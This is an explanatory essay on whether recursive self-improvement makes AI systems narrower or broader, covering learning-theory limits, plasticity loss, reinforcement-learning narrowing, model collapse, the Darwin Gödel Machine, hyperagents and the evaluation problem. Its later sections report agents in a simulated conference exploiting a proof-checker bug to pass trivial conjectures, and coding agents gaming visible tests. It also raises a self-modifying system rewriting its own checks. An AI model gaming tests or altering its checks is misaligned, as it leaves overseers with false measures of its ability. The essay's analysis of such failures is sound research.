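A system can also get worse at the task its score is supposed to measure. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) analyse how this happens in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. (This is Charles Wang, not the Pei Wang who defines intelligence as adaptation.) In their example, a program uses the sign of a polynomial to label points on a line as positive or negative. The polynomial's degree limits how many times the label can switch along the line. The program may raise the degree by one whenever this increases its utility, the internal score it uses to judge changes.

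Suppose that points above zero are really positive and points below zero are negative. The program trains on ten points, evenly spaced from −0.9 to 0.9, but somebody has mislabelled two of them, −0.5 and 0.7. If each switch falls midway between two training points, the results are:

| Degree | Training labels matched | New points labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 out of 10 | 100% |
| 3 | 9 out of 10 | 90% |
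| 5 | 10 out of 10 | 80% |

The fit to the training labels improves because the polynomial bends around the two mistakes, and each bend gives the wrong label to a tenth of the line. A polynomial of degree *m* − 1 can fit any labels on *m* points, so at degree 9 the program could match any labels on ten points. A perfect score on the training labels is then no evidence that the program has found a pattern, since it would also get one if the labels came from coin flips, and would then be right about new points only half the time.

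A system's capacity is the largest number of points for which its possible rules can produce every combination of labels. For polynomials of degree *d*, the capacity is *d* + 1. Under a standard learning guarantee, a system with enough examples will very probably find a rule almost as accurate as the best one available to it, wherever the examples come from. Charles Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if there is a limit on the capacity of everything the system could turn into. A system with more capacity needs more examples, so if its capacity can grow forever, no number of examples is enough for every version it might become.

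The limit has to apply to all the possible versions together. If each version contains just one fixed rule, no single version can adjust to the data, but a system that can choose among an unlimited number of versions may still pick one that matches its examples by luck.

To show that a system would run into this trouble, Charles Wang and colleagues assume that it values extra capacity for its own sake, as well as a better fit. Without this assumption, a program in the example that counted only correct training labels and raised the degree one step at a time would stop at degree 1, because degree 2 matches no more labels.

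*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the theorem to systems that people try to correct. Corrections are also a finite set of examples. If a user objects ten times when a system with unlimited capacity reveals private information, it could store those ten cases as exceptions and keep revealing all other private information.

Overfitting is a failure to generalize, which is different from becoming a specialist. Narrowed still does well on new programming problems, whereas an overfitted system does badly on new problems even in the field it trained on. The danger in the theorem also arises when a system can represent too many rules, not too few.

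### A safeguard with two checks

Charles Wang and colleagues propose that a system should accept a change only if it passes two checks:

- **Validation:** the error on a separate set of examples must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε allows for luck in the choice of examples, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having.
- **Capacity:** every rule the new version could use must belong to a fixed family whose capacity is at most *K*(*m*), a cap that depends on the number of training examples, *m*.

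If ε is 3 percentage points and τ is 2, the error on the validation examples must fall by at least 8 points. The real error has then very probably fallen by at least 2 points. A system that starts with an error of 30% and can reach 10% at best within the family can make at most ten such changes.

In the polynomial example, the validation check would normally reject degree 3, since it does worse on new points. The capacity check is still needed because a system that tries enough versions will eventually find one that does well on the validation examples by chance. The allowance ε covers every rule in the family at once, which is possible only if the family has limited capacity. The cap can rise as data accumulate, so it doesn't permanently limit improvement.

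A system that can rewrite itself might also rewrite the checks, so the guarantee holds only if the system cannot change them or can change them only in ways that preserve the cap. Nobody yet has a practical way to calculate a good upper limit on the capacity of a complex system with many changing parts, so a real safeguard might have to reject many useful changes.

The theorem also assumes that examples come independently from one unchanging source. A system breaks this assumption if it moves on to new kinds of work or if its actions affect what it sees next. Most of the analysis allows only one kind of change at a time, such as a new architecture or a new training method.

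The proof by Charles Wang and colleagues concerns the worst case. It shows that unlimited growth in capacity removes the guarantee that a system will learn, but the system may still learn. Large neural networks often predict well with far more capacity than they should have according to the theory. Wang and colleagues reply that the risk builds up when a system expands its capacity repeatedly. That is plausible, but they don't test it on a real self-modifying AI.

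The safeguard protects generality only if the validation examples cover a wide range of subjects. If all of them are programming problems, a change that ruins the system's knowledge of law can pass both checks.

Charles Wang and colleagues also describe a system that actually loses the ability to learn. Suppose a system limits itself to a fixed amount of memory, perhaps to save money. It may then be unable to learn even a rule as simple as "numbers from *k* upwards are positive", because *k* has more possible values than the system's memory has states. Restoring the memory would fix this, if the system or its developers notice the loss.

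### Forgetting old tasks and struggling with new ones

Further training can make a neural network worse at tasks it has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a weight might work best at 2 for translating French but at 6 for reading X-rays. If the network learns French and then trains only on X-rays, training will move the weight towards 6, and the network will get worse at French. If this happened repeatedly, a general system would become specialised in the tasks it was trained on most recently.

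Some remedies for forgetting are available for software but not for people. Developers can keep the old version, include some French in the later training, or give each task its own weights. A single network of limited size still has to trade off retaining what it has learned against adjusting to new data, but a self-improving system doesn't have to overwrite its only copy.

Long training can also make a network slower to learn anything new, even if it remembers its old tasks. This effect, called loss of plasticity, would make a system more like Frozen than like Narrowed. Researchers have known about it for more than two decades. Dohare and colleagues (2024) found it in networks trained for a long time on changing tasks made from images of handwritten digits, and smaller networks lost plasticity sooner.

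Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that represents words. They used the following procedure:

1. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian.
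2. They made a copy of the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, a language the model had not studied.
3. They measured how quickly the copy's prediction errors fell, then threw the copy away.
4. They went back to English with fresh text and repeated the cycle, up to 48 times.

Learning other languages helped the larger models with Vietnamese at first. The 314-million-parameter model improved by more than 1.5% on the measure of learning, compared with its result after one cycle. But every model eventually got worse. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, and one with 83 million parameters after the seventh.

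The researchers then fitted a formula for when the decline begins. If *P* is the number of parameters and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token tasks,

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77%. By the formula, the decline begins after 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with a billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. Larger models process fewer tokens per parameter before the decline begins, about 1,300 for the 7-billion-parameter model compared with 1,800 for the smaller one.

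These two figures go well beyond the sizes that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested, but they fit an earlier study by Springer and colleagues (2025). In that study, models with 1 billion parameters became harder to fine-tune after training on more than 2 trillion tokens, while models with 7 billion showed no consistent decline after 2 trillion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe the effect as relatively small, since their models still learned Vietnamese, but somewhat more slowly.

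Abrupt changes of task may exaggerate the problem. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that most earlier experiments switched tasks suddenly, and reports that smoother transitions reduce the loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained the three smallest models in this comparison (5, 12 and 27 million parameters) on a constant mixture of all eight languages. These models lost plasticity too, so sudden changes can't be the only cause. They may speed up the loss, though, since the largest of the three took longer to fall below its starting level on the constant mixture, at 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion.

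The exact cause is unknown. In a model with 53 million parameters, more than 95% of the units in one layer became almost inactive. But in the 12-million-parameter model, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, while the model's ability to learn kept getting worse. Possible remedies include resetting inactive units, which Dohare and colleagues proposed, and limiting how large the weights can grow. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not test these remedies on their models.

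Some researchers describe loss of plasticity as a fundamental property of neural network training. That may be true of a single network trained indefinitely by standard methods, but a self-improving system need not consist of one such network. It could train a successor from scratch on its data, which would restore plasticity but require a new training run.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow a model?

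Many reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at each of a set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions, and training makes it more likely to repeat the reasoning that led to correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model new ways of reasoning or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

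They often measure this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose training makes a model much better at problem A but removes its small chance of solving problem B.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
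| Problem A, one attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 11% | 45% |
| Average, 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

The training has made the model four times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but it can now solve only one of the two problems, however often it tries.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern in experiments across several language model families, model sizes, training algorithms and benchmarks. The paper concludes that all the reasoning paths of the trained models already existed in the base models (the models before reinforcement learning). The trained models also could not solve some problems that their base models could.

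The measure can overstate the base model's ability. If a question has only two possible answers, random guessing will almost certainly produce the right one within ten attempts, without any reasoning. This matters much less for problems that require a long program or a complete proof. The experiments date from early 2025, so they do not show whether newer training methods have the same limit.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that the standard method often fails to extend the range of problems a model can solve, and sometimes narrows it. It explains that a model which never solves a problem produces no successful reasoning for the training to reinforce, so the hardest problems teach it nothing. The paper argues that a curriculum, which orders the training so that practice on easier problems can prepare the model for harder ones,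 can extend a model's range beyond that of its base model. If the model then solves problems it failed before, given the same large number of attempts, its range has grown.

The two papers therefore largely agree about the standard method but disagree about what reinforcement learning can do in general. The narrowing seems to result from how developers choose problems and rewards, so it may well be fixable. Most users would still prefer the trained model in the table, because they want a right answer on the first attempt. Problem B matters more for a self-improving system than for those users, because even a 2% chance of success would give the system something to learn from in its next round of training.

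### Systems that mark their own work

A system can reinforce its errors if it decides which of its own answers are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Of the 30 wrong answers, 20 come from the same false rule and 10 are random slips. The model then checks its answers and trains on those it approves. It uses the same false rule when checking, so it approves all 20 answers that came from that rule, although it judges the other 80 correctly 90% of the time.

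| | Original answers | Approved answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 63 |
| Wrong because of the false rule | 20 | 20 |
| Other mistakes | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 84 |

The share of correct answers rises from 70% to 75%, so training on the approved answers may well improve the model overall. But the share of answers produced by the false rule also rises, from 20% to 24%, and further rounds could strengthen the rule further. The model's own checks would not detect this, because they count every approved answer as correct.

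There is evidence that real models have this kind of trouble. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites research in which flawed reflection strengthened a model's incorrect beliefs. It also notes that a well-known method, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, stops producing gains after a few rounds.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on AI systems that help to improve themselves, describes a study in which nine language models revised translations of literary works in seven language pairs. The revisions improved fluency, style and terminology, but they improved faithfulness to the original meaning less, and less consistently. The revisions mostly moved the text closer to what the revising model would have written itself.

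The obvious remedy is an independent check. A program can run the model's code, and a proof checker can check each line of its proof, without sharing the model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues report that training on a model's own output works where a reliable check exists, as in programming and mathematics, and works less well where none does. They rank formal verifiers as the strongest checks and a model's unaided evaluation of its own output as the weakest. Systems with stronger checks have also improved themselves more.

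Self-confirming errors are therefore avoidable in some fields, but the remedy can make a system less general. A system that improves quickly at programming and hardly at all at diplomacy may become more uneven in its abilities without getting worse at anything. People could supply some of the missing judgements, but only slowly, and they may have to wait years to judge some outcomes, such as whether a treaty lasts.

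### When self-generated data degrade a model

Even without systematic errors, models can lose abilities if each generation trains only on the output of the one before. Suppose the first model learns from 100 examples, one of which belongs to a rare type, such as a sentence in an unusual dialect. The model learns the proportions perfectly and generates 100 new examples for its successor. Each new example has a 1% chance of being in the dialect, so there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them are. If that happens, the dialect will be missing from the training data of every later model. After ten generations, the chance that the dialect has disappeared is over 80%.

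Common types of example are much less likely to vanish than rare ones, so the data become less varied over time. Researchers call this degradation model collapse. The successors are narrower than the original because they have lost the unusual cases. Zhang and colleagues argue that collapse would affect even a system that understood itself perfectly, because the fault lies in the data, not the system's design.

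Keeping the original 100 examples in every training set would stop the dialect from vanishing, though its share could still shrink as generated examples piled up. Further training may still not be worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) that even a tiny fraction of generated data can cause a form of collapse in which larger training sets no longer improve performance.

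A system that keeps training on finite samples of its own output, with no information from outside, seems bound to lose variety. Most self-improving systems can instead collect fresh data from the world, or use a reliable check to decide which generated examples to keep, and self-generated data can then help a model. The check also has to accept variety, because one that rewards only the most common way of solving a problem can speed up the loss of other ways.

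### Building specialists instead of becoming one

A system might also divide its work among specialists because that is the most efficient way to improve. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could do all its own research, but Gans suggests that an AI built for research would do it faster and better. One such specialist might find a way to turn wood into metal suitable for paperclips. This follows an idea in economics, dating back at least to Charles Babbage in 1832, that mental work benefits from specialization as much as physical work does.

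Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specific goals. The paperclip AI then has the same problem as the people who built it, because an AI that it creates may not share its aims. It can safely create a research specialist because it can withhold resources from that specialist. But a specialist in gaining power would become stronger than the paperclip AI and take all the resources, leaving it with no paperclips, so the paperclip AI would not create one. Gans concludes that an AI of this kind might limit its own power.

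This argument is mainly about control, but it also gives a reason to expect self-improvement to produce narrow systems. The original AI need not lose any abilities, although it might drop some that its specialists had taken over. The whole group could do more than the original AI, as in Drexler's collection of services. By Gans's reasoning, the group would still lack any ability that was too dangerous for the original AI to delegate.

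Gans assumes, rather than shows, that a self-improving system has to use specialists. Gans also considers an integrated AI that could rewrite itself and keep its original goals. Such an AI could learn to gain power without creating a rival, so the argument for self-restraint would fail. Gans leaves open whether an AI could commit its future self to its present goals.

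## How can self-improvement make a system more capable across the board?

A change to a system helps with many tasks at once if those tasks all depend on what the change improves. A robot that finds a better grip for cups gets better at handling cups, but if it finds a better way to practise, it should master cups, plates and door handles sooner, as well as objects it has not yet been shown. Self-improvement is therefore most likely to be broad when a system gets better at improving, and researchers need a way to distinguish this from getting better at a particular task.

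### A test for a better improver

Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, propose such a test in a survey of self-improving robots. They divide a system into a learner and an improver. The learner is what the robot can do and predict. The improver chooses what to practise, judges the attempts and turns them into updates. To compare a revised improver with the old one, an examiner would:

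1. make two identical copies of one learner
2. give each improver a copy, with the same limits on robot time, computing power and human help
3. test the two resulting learners on tasks that played no part in developing either improver
4. compare how much each learner gained.

Let *J*(*x*) be the score of a learner *x* on the test tasks, and let *U*(φ, *x*) be the learner that an improver φ makes out of *x* within the limits. The gain from a starting learner *x*₀ is

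*G*(φ) = *J*(*U*(φ, *x*₀)) − *J*(*x*₀)

The revised improver φ′ has an advantage if *G*(φ′) − *G*(φ) is positive on average over many runs. Suppose the learner can pick up 40% of objects at the start. The old improver raises this to 55% and the revised one to 65%, so their gains are 15 and 25 points and the advantage is 10 points. Han and colleagues warn that the difference can be positive even when both improvers make the learner worse. If the learner falls from 40% to 30% with the old improver and to 35% with the revised one, the revised one is still 5 points ahead. They therefore want researchers to report each gain as well as the difference.

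The examiner can give both improvers the same recorded experience, which shows how well each one uses it. The examiner can instead let each improver collect its own experience, which also tests how well it chooses useful practice.

A higher benchmark score doesn't pass this test, because it measures the learner rather than the improver. If a robot goes from 40% to 80% in a year, its improver may not have changed, since an unchanged routine can keep adding skill. More data or more human help could also explain the rise. Among programming agents, skill is a rather poor guide to the ability to improve. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a system whose agents produce modified versions of themselves. An agent's own score correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with how good its descendants would be, compared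 with 0.63 to 0.78 for a score pooled over its descendants.

Luo and colleagues set a stricter standard for recursion. An improver must get better by learning from its earlier repairs, and then use what it learned to produce an even better version of itself. They found no study of physical robots that isolates either effect. Controlled comparisons are easier with software, because a computer can test each version with few resources and undo a bad change.

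### Better designs, better data and division of labour

Genewein and colleagues describe three routes by which AI could improve itself, and compare each to a process in human evolution.

What they call genetic self-improvement changes the code and designs of AI systems, including network architectures, training methods and chips. These affect how much ability a system gets from a given amount of data and computing power, so improving them should help with the widest range of tasks. If a new training method needs half the computing power, developers can use the other half to train the system on any subject they choose. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year over the last decade. Researchers have measured such gains in both image recognition and language, though different discoveries may have produced them. A design can also favour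 a single field, as AlphaFold's does. People cannot quickly rewrite their own genes, but an AI can quickly rewrite code, so this route may matter more for AI than it has for humans.

Memetic self-improvement works through reusable knowledge and data, such as software tools, proofs, notes and new training material. AlphaZero improved this way while its design stayed the same. It searched ahead to find better moves than its network suggested alone, then trained the network on the results, which made the next search more effective. How far such gains spread depends on what the system produces. A million games of Go are useful for playing Go, while a program that catches statistical errors could help in medicine, economics and AI research. Even closely related experience can hurt performance, as in an experiment Luo and colleagues describe in the video game Minecraft, where it lowered an agent's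 success at the stone-tool stage from 15% to 5%.

In cooperative self-improvement, agents divide up the work and specialize. This frees resources for the group to grow and specialize further. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food, no matter what books he owned. The group can become more capable across the board while each member becomes narrower, but it improves only in areas where somebody has a reason to create a specialist. It is unclear how much this route will matter. In today's groups of AI agents, the specialists are often one general model with different instructions, and the groups gain mostly from working in parallel.

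### Can a group of specialists be superintelligent?

Genewein and colleagues allow a superintelligence to be a collective, so it could in principle consist entirely of specialists. Suppose a collective has 1,000 members, each of which outperforms large teams of human experts in one field and can do nothing else. If the collective sends each problem to the right members and combines their answers well, it outperforms people in all 1,000 fields. It is a superintelligence if those fields cover virtually everything people do. Drexler's AI services would also qualify if they worked together this well.

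Coordination is the difficult part. Planning a new hospital involves medicine, engineering, finance and law, and some member of the collective has to divide up the project and notice when the engineers' plan breaks a medical rule. This member could be a specialist in coordination, but it would need to understand something about every field. A collective may therefore need at least one fairly general member, even if that member is not superhuman at anything.

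In the collectives that Genewein and colleagues consider, most members are AGI agents, which are already general before they specialize. A fully automated company might solve problems that none of its agents could, much as a research institute can do work beyond any single scholar. AI collectives would also have advantages over human ones. Their operators could train one specialist on many lifetimes of simulated experience and copy it as often as needed. An AI chief executive could communicate with every employee directly, so the company would need fewer layers of management.

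We do not know how much more intelligent a group becomes if all its members are copies of one model. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, but copies may share blind spots. One agent could also persuade many others to accept its mistake.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine improved

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove this for most useful changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one programming agent, which consists of a language model and some code that gives the model tools and instructions. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent rewrites only the code around it:

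1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. This agent receives the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it gets more.
4. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, which tests fixing problems in real software, compared with 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools, and learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The archive was useful because some of the best agents descended from ones that had scored worse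 than their parents.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the best agents a different language model or a different test. The table compares them with the original agent under the same conditions.

| What changed | Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| model: o3-mini | SWE-bench | 23.0% | 33.0% |
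| test: evolved on SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| test: evolved on Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gains carried over to every new condition, but unevenly. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench gained almost as much on Polyglot as the one that evolved there. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the one that evolved there. Agents that evolved only on Python tasks also did well in other programming languages. All of these tests are about programming, so they can't show whether the system would improve at anything else.

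In a control experiment, the original agent made every change, and the gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the evolved agents had become better at improving agents as well as at the tasks. The experiment falls slightly short of the test that Han and colleagues propose, because the two sets of agents diverged after the first few changes and the improvers were then working on different learners.

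### Does the ability to improve carry over?

Rewriting an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at rewriting itself. This doesn't work for other skills, since an agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily write better code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also used a fixed step to decide what to change, and its designers had written that step for programming.

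Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), again led by Jenny Zhang, made that step editable as well in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program containing both the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes, and it can rewrite either. The researchers tested this in two other fields: predicting whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper, and writing the reward rule for training a simulated four-legged robot. In the robot task, the agents practised writing rules for walking forward, but the final test was to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on the final tests, where higher is better.

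| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each field | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents with an editable improver | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Making the improver editable clearly helped. Most of the hyperagents' robot rules led the robot to jump, while the hand-adapted system's rules often only made it stand tall. But the hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant. The zeros for paper decisions are also misleading, because the starting agent scored zero only for not giving its answers in the required format. On programming, the hyperagents improved about as much as the original system had.

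The researchers then moved the evolved hyperagents to a new field, grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. They kept the improvers fixed and let each produce up to 50 new agents. The starting improver had a median gain of zero, and improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained little or nothing. The transferred hyperagents gained 0.630, according to Luo and colleagues. A further check showed that nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes changes rather than the part that does the task. During their earlier runs, the hyperagents had developed a lasting memory and a way to track each version's performance, both useful in any field.

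This is the best evidence in this line of research that an ability to improve can transfer from one field to another. But the size of the gain may overstate the progress, because here too the starting agent scored zero for using the wrong format. An improver that can fix the format produces a large gain without making the agent a better judge of proofs. Zhang and colleagues say that their experiments, which used fixed models and fixed benchmarks, do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

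Luo and colleagues describe several related systems with more mixed results. In one, AIDE², an agent rewrote the code of a second agent that does research. Seven of the changes also helped on four benchmarks that were not used to choose them. But when the improved research agent took over the job of making changes, the final result was 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-designed agent that had done the job before. The research agent had become better at research, but not clearly better at improving agents. Another system, SpecRSI, comes closer to passing the test. Its original and updated improvers worked on the same program and produced gains of 5.7 and 6.9 percentage points, respectively.

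Some gains also carry over to newer models. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that an agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 57.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Lite when it ran on GPT-5, matching the best agents designed by people. But the paper also mentions results from another self-improving agent suggesting that extra tools and instructions can interrupt a strong model's reasoning. A feature that makes up for one model's weakness may hinder a model without that weakness.

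### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents used language models with fixed weights, but AI companies retrain their models, increasingly with help from AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

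The success rate doubled in seven months, which is fast progress at AI research. It is harder to tell exactly how much the agents improved, because researchers choose which tasks to give them. The agents have improved by more than the success rate indicates if researchers now give them harder tasks than in March, and by less if researchers have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents.

The gap between 79% and 25% shows that AI's abilities are uneven even within AI research, which limits how much AI can speed up the whole process. Suppose a project is split equally between two kinds of work, and AI makes one of them ten times faster. The project still takes 55% as long as before, so it is only about 1.8 times faster. To make the whole project ten times faster, AI would have to speed up both kinds of work tenfold.

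This may help explain why Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

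AI may have contributed even if the rate of progress stayed steady. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at the same pace. If AI research is also getting harder, progress might have slowed without AI's help. A month after the October report, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). His claim is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless he was talking about later work or using the term to mean any use of AI to help build new models.

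The companies' figures measure how well AI does research tasks and how fast the companies progress, but not whether AI's contributions made the next models better at law or medicine as well as programming. They also don't compare how well older and newer AI systems improve the same starting model. A company could test this by having last year's agents and this year's agents each try to improve a copy of one small model with the same computing budget, then testing both resulting models in many fields.

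### The evaluation problem

A self-improving system needs a signal for choosing which changes to keep. For broad improvement, the signal has to reflect general ability and keep working after the system becomes more capable than people. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement.

Suppose version 11 of a system is better than any doctor, and version 12 recommends a different treatment for some patients. No human expert can reliably tell which version is right. A clinical trial could settle it, but it might take five years, and by then the system could have gone through hundreds more versions. Without a better way to compare versions, the developers would have to choose between improving the system slowly and accepting changes they can't check. If the system judged its own changes, it could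 reinforce its errors.

Strong systems also exploit mistakes in their tests. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference where agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. The trick soon spread to other agents, whose recorded successes then no longer reflected mathematical ability. Luo and colleagues describe a robotics benchmark in which coding agents improved on the tests they could consult, but lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 when the examiners made hidden changes to the conditions.

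One proposed answer is to have AI create the tests, so that they become harder as fast as the system improves. Genewein and colleagues mention several ways to do this:

- **Competition:** Two systems play against each other, and the rules determine the winner. No human has to know the best move, but a game tests only the abilities that help to win it.
- **Setting and solving problems:** One system writes problems for another to solve. This works best if a program can check the answers.
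- **Compression:** A system that predicts data well can store it in fewer bits, and anyone can measure the length of a file. The data can come from any field, which makes this the broadest of the three, but good prediction is not the same as good planning.

The other answer is to set open-ended goals, such as making scientific progress. A system that kept making important discoveries in many sciences would need broad ability, and the goal would never become too easy. But discoveries are rare, so the system would get feedback only occasionally, and it would be hard to tell which of its many changes had helped.

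Developers can also let the judges improve along with the system. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, another system that Luo and colleagues describe, a new AI judge replaces the current one only if it does better on a fixed set of cases with known answers. Agents that evolved with changing judges solved 82.1% of 28 new programming tasks, compared with 75.0% for agents whose judges stayed the same, though the researchers ran each version only once. The fixed cases stop the standard from drifting, but people can't supply the answers for problems beyond human ability.

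AI could also help catch cheating. At the simulated conference, some agents objected to the trick without being told to. They pointed it out to the others, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers think these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in a human. This would not work if the cheats persuaded the objectors to join them.

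Even with better tests, somebody would still have to decide which abilities a system needs to improve to become more capable across the board. Chen and colleagues cite an Anthropic essay reporting that, as of May 2026, the company's AI, Claude, wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted, while choosing which research problems matter remained a bottleneck. They point out that checking whether a result is correct is a different problem from deciding what is worth evaluating.
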